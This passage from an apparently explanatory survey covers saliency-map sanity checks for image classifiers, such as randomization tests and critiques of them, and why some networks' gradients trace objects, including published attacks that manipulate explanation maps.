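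Comparing a gradient map with random noise gave values close to zero on all four measures, so high values do indicate similarity. The main results were:

| Method | With scrambled weights | With scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Kept the shape of the object but not the signs | Kept the shape of the digit, with changed signs |
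| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed visibly but still marked most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM maps also hardly changed when the weights were random. For a network that estimated patients' ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map looked virtually the same with trained weights as with completely random ones.

The measures did not always agree. For integrated gradients, the correlation of magnitudes stayed high, while the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The Grad-CAM maps of Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals by SSIM as the guided backpropagation maps did, although the paper counts Grad-CAM as passing.

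### Edges from an untrained network

A single convolutional layer can be enough to produce edges in a gradient map. Take a row of pixels and a layer of neurons that each compute ReLU(2 × pixel − next pixel), and let the score be the sum of their outputs. The weights 2 and −1 stand for random, untrained ones. Where the row is flat, every neuron is on and each pixel has a derivative of 2 − 1 = 1. Where the brightness jumps from 10 to 200, the neuron at the jump receives 20 − 200 and switches off. This leaves a derivative of −1 just before the jump and 2 just after it, so the map changes only at the edge. (A fall from 200 to 10 leaves every neuron on, so this filter misses it.)

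*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* makes the same argument for filters of 3 by 3 pixels and suggests that something similar may hold for deeper networks. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, SmoothGrad passes the test, but its maps of a scrambled network look like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. A method can therefore pass the test and still trace outlines that do not come from training.

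Guided backpropagation reproduces much more of the image than its edges. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. A neuron is on only if its filter at least slightly resembles the image patch. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and four neurons are on, with random filters (0.5, 0.9), (1.2, −0.4), (0.8, −0.6) and (0.3, 0.2). The first number in each filter must be positive, while the second varies at random.

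Guided backpropagation drops negative signals from the layer above, so it adds up only positive multiples of these filters. With equal signals, the sum is (2.8, 0.1), almost a copy of the patch. The plain gradient also lets negative signals through. If the signals are 1, −1, −1 and 1, the sum is (−1.2, 2.1), which looks nothing like the patch.

Nie and colleagues prove that in a random network with one convolutional layer, the guided backpropagation map approaches the image itself as the number of filters grows, whatever the class. The DeconvNet adds up filters whether or not their neurons are on, so the filters bear no relation to the image patch and the result is noise. Adding max-pooling makes the DeconvNet behave much like guided backpropagation, because pooling mostly selects neurons that are on.

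Small patches help because a network needs fewer filters to reproduce them. A random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better picture than a network with 70,000 neurons each connected to the whole image, even though the second network's image was smaller.

Training makes the copy less complete, because trained filters do not respond to many patches, such as those without edges, and the map leaves these out. In experiments with VGG-16, scrambling the fully connected layers barely altered the guided backpropagation map, but scrambling convolutional layers changed it. With all weights random, the map reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, whereas with trained weights much of the background disappeared. The map therefore depends on what the network has learned, but mainly in the convolutional layers, which detect patterns, and hardly at all in the fully connected layers, which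 choose between classes.

In another experiment, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, but VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

### Why positive relevance ends in one pattern

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many relevance rules also failed the randomization test. They traced the failure of the z⁺ rule, which passes on only positive contributions, to a property of matrix products. At each layer, the rule multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix of nonnegative shares.

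Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second sends 40% and 60%. With a semicolon between rows, the matrix and its powers are:

A = (0.7, 0.4; 0.3, 0.6)

A² = (0.61, 0.52; 0.39, 0.48)

A³ = (0.58, 0.56; 0.42, 0.44)

The first column shows where relevance ends up if it starts at the first neuron, and the second column shows the same for the second. After five layers, both columns are (0.57, 0.43) to two decimal places. If the two neurons at the top stand for two classes, both classes get the same map.

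Negative shares can prevent this. For example, the columns of B = (1.2, −0.3; −0.2, 1.3) also add up to one, so the total relevance is conserved. But the columns of B³ = (1.95, −1.43; −0.95, 2.43) are further apart than those of B. The maps stay different, though they contain larger numbers that partly cancel.

The matrices in a real network differ from layer to layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that their product still converges to a matrix whose columns all point in the same direction, provided that the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. Each multiplication by a positive matrix mixes the columns, so the new columns lie between the old ones and the range of directions shrinks. Once it has shrunk to a single direction, the layers above can change only the overall size and sign of the map. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers because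 each neuron mixes only nearby positions.

To measure this, they propagated pairs of random relevance lists from near the output down through VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The methods other than LRP-0 and DeepLIFT generally reached at least 0.99. In the small network, the median for z⁺ was within a millionth of 1. LRP-αβ with the common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, despite its negative shares. Much larger values of α and β can prevent convergence, but they make the maps rather noisy.

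DeepLIFT provides the best evidence for this explanation. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when the researchers removed that interaction, it converged too. The methods that converged also gave nearly the same map for the correct class and for a random one, with SSIM close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the code behind *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The bug had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the lower layers were randomized. Once the bug is fixed, these maps do change when the lower layers are randomized, as Nie and colleagues had found. The claim that guided backpropagation ignores all the weights was therefore wrong, but the method is still insensitive to the upper layers.

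*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives one theoretical explanation for guided backpropagation and several LRP rules, based on how closely the maps align with the input. It reports that this explanation predicts the maps' behaviour better than the earlier theories.

### The missing signs

The argument over integrated gradients began with a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that networks with random parameters produce maps similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* that the similarity was due to how the researchers had compared the maps.

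Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline all those pixels get an attribution of exactly zero. If two maps share hundreds of zeros and no value is negative, the zeros tie for last place in both rankings and raise the rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly showed this with pairs of random lists, whose correlation was already above 0.8 when half the positions were zero in both.

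They then repeated the comparison on 50 images in three ways:

| Values compared | Correlation after scrambling |
|---|---|
| Magnitudes at all pixels | Close to 1 |
| Magnitudes at non-black pixels | About 0.4 |
| Signed values at all pixels | 0 |

The middle value comes from the image, because integrated gradients in a scrambled network amount to the image multiplied by random numbers, so bright pixels tend to get larger magnitudes than dim ones. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the images by random numbers without a network, the average correlation was 0.424.

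The size of the values also changes. As the weights become random, the class score falls, and so does the total of the integrated gradients. Rescaling the map for display hides this.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published after the reply, included signed correlations and found the same drop to zero. The two sides then largely agreed on the numbers. Adebayo and colleagues stressed that an analyst could still mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that visualisation needed more work. Integrated gradients depend on the network, but a recognisable object in an unsigned map is not evidence of what the network has learned.

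### The choice of task and network

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a saliency method need not be at fault when it gives similar maps for trained and random networks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should mark the digit. A random network may also respond to the digit, because nothing else is there. Many ImageNet photographs also show one centred object.

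They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on something that a random network would not single out. In one task, half the digits were missing their lower half, and the network had to tell which images were incomplete. The trained network's guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network, even on complete digits.

In another task, some images contained a rectangle or an empty circle as well as the digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Guided backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

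The last task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. In each pair, the photograph from a particular group of classes determined the label, here the espresso. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy, and guided backpropagation marked only the espresso. Maps of a random network and of the same ResNet-18 before fine-tuning marked both photographs.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass the test on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish the methods. Their evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye, but it fits the theory of Nie and colleagues. Guided backpropagation depends on the convolutional layers, which may have learned to suppress the irrelevant object. Comparing a trained network with a random one does not show whether the map would change for another class.

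The design of the network can also decide the result. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested networks that find and name several objects in a photograph. They scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the texture changed and whether the map of the random network looked like an edge detector. Higher scores mean greater sensitivity to the weights:

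| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Averaging either method over noisy copies left the scores unchanged. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method. The study used only 15 images and subjective scoring, but two of the results have clear causes. Guided backpropagation drops negative signals at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so there the method reduces to the plain gradient. In Faster R-CNN, scrambling produced a checkerboard pattern in the guided backpropagation maps. The repeated pattern kept SSIM high even though it had shifted across the image.

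### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. For two patches A and B from the maps before and after scrambling, the version of SSIM they analyse is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

μ_A and μ_B are the patches' means, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and σ_AB is their covariance, which measures how much their values rise and fall together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose both patches have the same mean and a variance of 1, and C₂ is 0.01. If half the pattern survives, so that σ_AB is 0.5, SSIM is about 0.50. If the patches are unrelated noise, σ_AB is 0 and SSIM is about 0.005.

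Binder and colleagues prove that, when patch means are fixed and covariances are non-negative, the expected SSIM is smallest at zero covariance. A method that ignores the network and draws new random numbers for every map therefore gets an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so part of their good score may come from this noise. This could also explain why the smooth Grad-CAM maps had a high SSIM in the original experiment.

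They also object that the scrambled network may still respond to the image in much the same way as the trained one. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no change to the layers above can make the lake affect the score. The researchers scrambled everything above layer 12 in VGG-16 and compared LRP maps. The maps still marked facial features, the outline of a fish and a golf ball, but not the lake or the grass.

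They also argue from probability. Suppose one group of neurons has outputs at least ten times as large as those of another group of equal size, and the next neuron weights these outputs at random. The weaker group then has at most about a 3% chance of making a positive contribution at least as large as a positive one from the stronger group. If the weaker group has a hundred times as many neurons, the bound rises to 25%. Strongly active regions therefore often dominate after scrambling, but a large background can weaken the effect.

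Some networks also contain connections that bypass the scrambled layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single convolutional layer near the output of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map also hardly changed, because most of the relevance passed through the bypass. A completely different map would have been misleading, since the network had changed only a little.

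Binder and colleagues then compared the randomization test with a removal test. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred copies and measured the drop in the network's output. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the randomization test, however, guided backpropagation had done worse than all three.

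This disagreement doesn't show that the removal test is right. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map improves its score in some removal tests without adding information about the network, and grainy gradient maps may have been at a similar disadvantage here. Several of the researchers had also helped develop LRP. But the mathematical point about noise doesn't depend on the removal test. The researchers recommend using randomization only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map.

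### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two fixes. Their Smooth test averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before making the comparison, and scrambles the network from the lowest layer up, so that no trained features from lower layers remain.

Averaging raised the similarity most for gradient-based methods, as expected if noise had been helping them. It barely affected guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only part of the differences in the original test.

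The Efficient test drops the direct comparison between maps. It scrambles the whole network at once and measures the relative increase in the map's complexity:

score = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map of the scrambled network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. If 85% of the original map's values fall in one bin and 5% in each of three others, the entropy is 0.59. If scrambling changes the shares to 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the entropy rises to 1.33 and the score is 1.27. A method that always produces random numbers scores about zero, because its maps are equally complex before and after scrambling.

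This avoids rewarding noise, but the histogram ignores where the values are. If scrambling moved all the highlights from a dog to a cat without changing their strength, the score would be zero even though the map now highlighted a different animal.

The new test reversed one well-known result, placing guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was consistently best across four combinations of images and network. In some combinations, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random maps. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so every method passes the yes-or-no check that Binder and colleagues recommend.

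Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests were. A reliable test should give stable results after small disturbances to the image or the network and different results after large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original and revised tests all scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The revised versions usually did better, but often by less than the variation between runs.

### How to read a pass or a failure

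Passing the tests was already a selling point in 2019, as the title *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* shows. Researchers still use the tests to support new methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports falling correlations under cascading randomization, and *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports low correlations after scrambling layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the Efficient test to remote-sensing images.

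Passing a randomization test is weak evidence because it shows at most that the map changes with the weights. It doesn't show that the marked pixels affected the score, and it doesn't make a map that falls on an object any more trustworthy.

A failed randomization test needs an explanation before it counts against a saliency method. If the scrambled network gives nearly the same scores as the original, its map should stay similar. If the scores have changed but the map hasn't, the cause could still be shared zeros, discarded signs or a repeated pattern that inflates the similarity measure.

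According to the theory, guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule lose most of the information from the layers that choose between classes, so their maps are poor evidence of why the network preferred one class to another. The maps can still show which patterns the lower layers respond to. Sixt and colleagues suggest that this may be enough for detecting signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features can be predictive by themselves.

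Sixt and colleagues used a more direct check, keeping the trained network and comparing its maps for two classes. This avoids judging a method by a random network that nobody would use. The maps need not differ much for closely related classes, though, since a network may recognise a tabby and a tiger cat by mostly the same fur.

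## Networks whose gradients follow objects, 2018–2026

The plain gradient of an ordinary image classifier looks mostly like noise. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks whose plain gradients trace the edges of objects. They only scaled and clipped the gradients for display, so the closer match to objects must have come from the networks.

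### Training against adversarial changes

These networks had learned to resist adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches around each training image x for the change δ that most increases the loss L, a measure of the network's error. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image:

minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

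Here y is the correct label and ε limits the size of the change.

A simple model in the same paper may explain why adversarial training alters the gradient. In the model, the label is +1 or −1, and one input matches it 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 other inputs is almost pure noise, with a mean of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label only 51.6% of the time. A classifier that averages these weak inputs is right more than 99% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise. But an adversary can reverse all their means by shifting each input by 0.08, which makes the classifier wrong nearly every time. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the first input and is right 95% of the time, even under this attack.

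The first classifier's gradient is spread thinly over 10,000 inputs, while the second's is concentrated on one, and each accurately describes its own classifier. Likewise, the grain in an ordinary network's map may reflect weak evidence that the network uses, and a robust network's clean map explains only that robust network. With the full training sets, adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and more so for larger ε.

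Tsipras and colleagues supported their claim about gradients with pictures and called these experiments exploratory. The 2020 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* noted that claims about the human alignment of robust networks still rested mostly on visualisations.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured the effect. They defined the alignment between an image x and the gradient of its class score S as

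α(x) = |x·∇S| / ‖∇S‖

For a linear classifier with two classes and no bias, the alignment equals the distance from the image to the nearest point where the decision changes. For example, if the image is (3, 4) and the classifier's weights are (1, 0), both the distance and the alignment are 3. If the weights are (3, 4), the gradient is a copy of the image and both values are 5, the largest possible for this image.

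To vary robustness in real networks, the researchers added a penalty on the squared size of the loss gradient. On ImageNet, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. Within a single network, however, more robust images did not visibly tend to have better-aligned maps. On handwritten digits, robustness and alignment were closely related within a network, but across networks the median alignment stopped rising at high robustness. Alignment measures how closely a map resembles the whole image, including the background, so it doesn't show how well the map locates an object.

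### Adding the same function to every class score

A gradient that traces an object may still say little about the classification. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed this with a short argument about the softmax. Add the same function g(x) to every class score fᵢ, and it cancels:

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

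The probabilities are the same for every possible image, but the gradient of each score changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g.

In the two-input network used earlier, let class A have the score h₁ − h₂ and class B the score h₂. At the input (2, 1), adding g = 2x₁ − 2x₂ to both has this effect:

| | Score A | Score B | Probability of A | Gradient of A | Gradient of A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | (0, 2) | (−1, 3) |
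| After | 4 | 3 | 0.73 | (2, 0) | (−1, 3) |

The map for class A moves entirely from x₂ to x₁, although the classifier behaves exactly as before. One could also choose g so that A's score becomes t·x, where t is a drawing of a rooster, and the gradient for A would then be that drawing on every photograph.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier. They summed the activity in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores then highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was "soccer ball", "maze" or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the alteration, because it has no effect on the loss. Lerma and Lucas point out that someone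 could plant the alteration in a shared model without changing any prediction.

The shift doesn't undermine the findings about robust networks. Tsipras and colleagues used gradients of the loss, which depends only on the probabilities. Etmann and colleagues mainly used class scores but got similar results from the difference between the two leading scores, where g cancels.

Using probabilities everywhere also causes problems, because their gradients shrink when the network is very confident. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is about 0.2 at p = 0.73 but about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, where small disturbances can obscure the map. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient greatly. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at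 most 0.001 but its derivative by up to 10.

The same shift can affect removal tests that use the class score, since removing pixels also changes g. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the drop in probability or accuracy.

### Class scores as a model of the images

The argument shows what score gradients could look like, which makes it puzzling that those of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what its images look like. If we treat exp(fᵢ(x)) as proportional to the probability density of image x within class i, and the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives back the softmax. The gradient of the score is then

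∇fᵢ(x) = ∇ log p(x | class i)

This gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class under the implicit model. Adding g to every score changes that model without changing how the network classifies images. On this account, a gradient map resembles an object when the implicit model resembles the real distribution of images.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One network was trained with an extra term, score matching, that brought its implicit model closer to the real images, and another with a term that moved it further away. A third had a penalty on the size of its score gradients. To inspect the implicit models, they started from random inputs, followed the gradient to images with a high class score and checked whether a separate classifier recognised the class.

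| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| With gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Pushed away from the real images | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The score-matched and gradient-penalty networks had the clearest gradient maps, and the network in the last row had the noisiest. The first two also had the highest remaining accuracy after the researchers removed the pixels that each network's map ranked lowest.

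The researchers then used maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to remove from the images given to the ordinary network. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalty networks worked better than the ordinary network's own. They may have been better at finding the parts of an image that any classifier needs, which is useful but does not explain what is particular to the ordinary network.

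The account is less convincing for ordinary networks. The ordinary network's implicit model gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so it was a poor model of photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret also do not explain why ordinary training would produce a good implicit model.

### Gradients that point along the data

Later explanations describe the gradient's direction. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and many researchers picture them as lying near a curved surface called the data manifold. At each image, the manifold's tangent space contains the small changes that keep the image realistic, such as slightly thickening a pen stroke. Scattering random dots over the image would fall outside this space.

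Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, proposed that a map is meaningful only if it lies close to this tangent space. They measured closeness as the length of the map's projection onto the tangent space, divided by the length of the map. In one set of digit images, each image had 1,024 pixels and the manifold had 10 dimensions, so a random map would score about √(10/1024), or 0.1.

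Gradients scored above chance on all six image sets. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and gradient times input always scored higher than the plain gradient. Adversarial training also brought gradients closer to the tangent space, whereas ordinary training moved them away from it as the network fitted the labels more closely. To know the tangent spaces, the researchers had to use images that an autoencoder had generated or reconstructed, rather than the original photographs.

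When Bordt and colleagues split a map for a digit into two parts, the part inside the tangent space had clear structure and the rest looked like scattered spots. For a 3, the structured part often gave negative values to places where extra strokes would make an 8. But any map projected into the tangent space looks structured, even a random one, because the space contains only realistic changes to the digit. As they acknowledge, a map can therefore resemble its subject without explaining anything.

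Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connected this geometry to robustness. For small random noise u, the output f changes by about ∇f·u. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². If only the noise pointing off the manifold remains, it is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the off-manifold part of the gradient. The ratio of the two is

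‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

A network that hardly reacts to off-manifold noise must have a gradient that lies almost entirely along the manifold. If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 off it, the off-manifold part makes up 16/25, or 64%, of the gradient's squared length. Reducing the off-manifold part to 1 lowers this share to 10%.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions. The network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell real images apart, but it can lose sensitivity off the manifold with little harm. In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, stronger penalties first reduced only the off-manifold sensitivity. Beyond some point they also reduced sensitivity along the manifold, and accuracy fell steeply. The network's gradients most resembled those of a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, when the penalty was of intermediate strength, so more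 robustness improves the maps only up to a point.

The paper also predicts where the gradient should fall. It divides an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. The best possible classifier has no gradient on the distractor. If cats and dogs appear equally often in front of every background, this classifier's map marks only the animal. Where the background helps to predict the label, as water does for ducks, it is part of the signal and may correctly appear in the map. Srinivas and colleagues add that tasks with many varied classes may have no distractor, and then even the best classifier's gradient need not pick out the object.

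One study tested robust networks on handwritten digits with a letter A added as a distractor. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. In this experiment, the closer match between gradients and the digit came with a real change in which parts of the image affected the output.

### Redrawing a map with an invisible change

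In ordinary networks, someone can change a map without touching the network. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for a change δ to the image that alters the map M as much as possible:

maximise D(M(x), M(x + δ)), with no pixel value changing by more than ε and the same predicted class

D measures the difference between the maps. One version increases as the pixels that originally ranked highest become less salient, and another increases as the map's centre of mass moves. The search takes up to 300 small steps and keeps the most altered map for which the prediction is unchanged.

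An attack on gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT maps alters the photograph to change the map. In examples from ImageNet, the highlights moved to places that a person would consider irrelevant, although the old and new photographs looked the same. Another version of the attack concentrates the map in a region chosen in advance. If that region were the object's bounding box, the attack would raise the localization score without changing the network.

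Curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes, makes this possible. For a small change δ,

∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. An attacker looks for a δ that barely changes the score but makes Hδ large. Take f = x₁ + 50x₂² at the input (1, 0), where the gradient is (1, 0). Raising x₂ to 0.02 increases f only from 1 to 1.02, but the gradient becomes (1, 2), so x₂ now ranks first. With a hundredth of the curvature, f = x₁ + 0.5x₂², the same step gives (1, 0.02) and the map hardly changes.

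A ReLU network's gradient changes only in jumps, so Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a smooth approximation, the softplus, while searching for the perturbation δ. The perturbations they found also worked on the original ReLU network.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, changed images so that their maps took on a chosen target pattern. They traced the vulnerability to curvature and proposed computing maps with softplus in place of ReLU:

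softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4, so a smaller β gives a smoother function and a saliency map that is harder to manipulate. The map then describes the smoothed network, which can differ from the original if β is very small.

Training can also make a network less curved. As Etmann and colleagues strengthened their penalty on ImageNet, the linear part of the network accounted for more of the difference between the two highest scores. Lower curvature is a plausible reason to expect networks with cleaner gradients to have more stable ones too.

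When the saliency map changes from one image to another, both gradients may correctly describe the network at their own image, but each may hold over such a short distance that a person cannot use it to explain the photograph.

### Building alignment into the network

B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, have a different kind of neuron. An ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum w·x. A B-cos neuron keeps its weights at length 1 and multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between weights and input:

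output = |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1) × w·x

For the input (3, 4) and B = 2, the weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input and give an output of 5. The weights (1, 0) give 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, whereas an ordinary linear neuron would give 3. A neuron can only give a large output if its weights resemble the input, so training for high scores on the correct class encourages the weights to resemble the input.

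For each image, the layers combine into a single set of effective weights. Multiplying these by the input gives contributions that add up exactly to the class score. The input also includes inverted colour values, so black pixels can contribute. Böhle and colleagues' networks were about as accurate on ImageNet as ordinary networks.

This is a stronger link to the calculation than an ordinary network's gradient, but the effective weights depend on the image. The contributions therefore do not predict the effect of changing a pixel, and removal tests are still necessary.

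### Training maps to match masks and people

Another approach is to train a network to produce maps that match an annotation. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised gradients in areas that a person had marked as irrelevant. In one experiment, the shade of a small grey square revealed the digit during training but was random during testing. Penalising gradients on the square restored most of the accuracy that an ordinary network lost, so the penalty changed what the network used as well as its map.

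Fel and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, compared networks' gradient maps with maps of the image parts that people found important for recognising the object. Among recent ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate networks tended to match the human maps less well. Adding a term to the training loss that pulled a network's gradient maps towards the human ones improved both the match and the accuracy. However, a network can become more accurate without its map becoming a better guide to what it uses, so accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness.

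In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained networks with object masks and measured overlap, accuracy and faithfulness. During training, they computed a Grad-CAM map for each image and added β − α to the loss, where α is the map's average value inside the mask and β is its average value outside.

Hundal and colleagues object that earlier penalties only discouraged values outside the mask, so a map that marks half of an object and nothing else incurs no penalty. Their own term is −0.5 for this map and −1 for one that fills the mask, so minimizing it pushes the map to cover the whole object. A network may need only a dog's head to name the breed, but Hundal and colleagues hold that reliable decisions should use the entire object. Their overlap score therefore measures how well a map fits that view.

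The table compares ordinary training with CAMAL for some of the 18 tested combinations of network and image set. ViT is a vision transformer, and MaxViT combines convolutions with attention.

| Network and images | Overlap (IoU) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pets | 10.8% → 67.2% | 73.9% → 78.2% |
| ViT, pets | 7.9% → 79.9% | 86.6% → 84.0% |
| MaxViT, pets | 7.5% → 73.9% | 93.8% → 93.9% |
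| ViT, flowers | 5.6% → 80.8% | 88.6% → 93.8% |
| ResNet-18, breast ultrasound | 14.4% → 33.9% | 80.1% → 84.1% |

Average accuracy rose in 16 of the 18 combinations, though often only slightly. Faithfulness improved much less than overlap. Across all combinations, the area under the deletion curve fell by 13.6% and the area under the insertion curve rose by 6.4%. The paper's headline gain of over 35% is relative to networks trained to match maps from CLIP, a general model of images and text. Those networks had overlaps of 12.5% or less, but CAMAL was more accurate in only half the combinations, so high overlap was evidently not necessary for high accuracy.

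Some of the gain in overlap could come from the score shift, because CAMAL computes its maps from class scores. Suppose the last layer receives two feature maps, one that distinguishes breeds and one that responds to any animal. If class A has the weights (1, 0) and class B has (−1, 0), only the first feature map affects the choice between them. Changing the weights to (1, 5) and (−1, 5) raises both scores equally and leaves every probability unchanged, but both Grad-CAM maps now mostly follow the animal. Training could reduce CAMAL's extra loss this way without changing what decides the breed. The changes in accuracy show that the networks also changed in other ways. Maps of the difference between two class scores would help separate those changes from the score shift.

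Hundal and colleagues also trained agents for four scenarios based on the video game Doom. The agents' saliency maps overlapped significantly more with the annotated objects, but the increase in reward was not statistically reliable. The maps came from the agents' estimates of the state's value, so a better match may not reveal more about why an agent chose an action.

### Training for the same evidence after a flip

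If a network recognises a motorcycle by its wheels, it should still do so when the photograph is flipped. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, turned this expectation into a training method that needs no masks. They argue that matching the Grad-CAM maps of an image and its flipped copy is not enough, since two unfaithful maps can agree while the network uses different evidence for each. For example, Akter and colleagues' consistency training of tumour classifiers improved localization but gave mixed results on faithfulness.

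Their method divides the image into 16 regions and adds them one at a time to a blank image. At each step it chooses the region that most improves a combined score, which is higher when the visible regions support the predicted class and the hidden ones do not. It stops when the visible regions alone give the class a probability of 0.7. It then flips the image, and the training loss is lower if the corresponding regions are chosen in the same order. The method uses only images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and for which the chosen regions are small.

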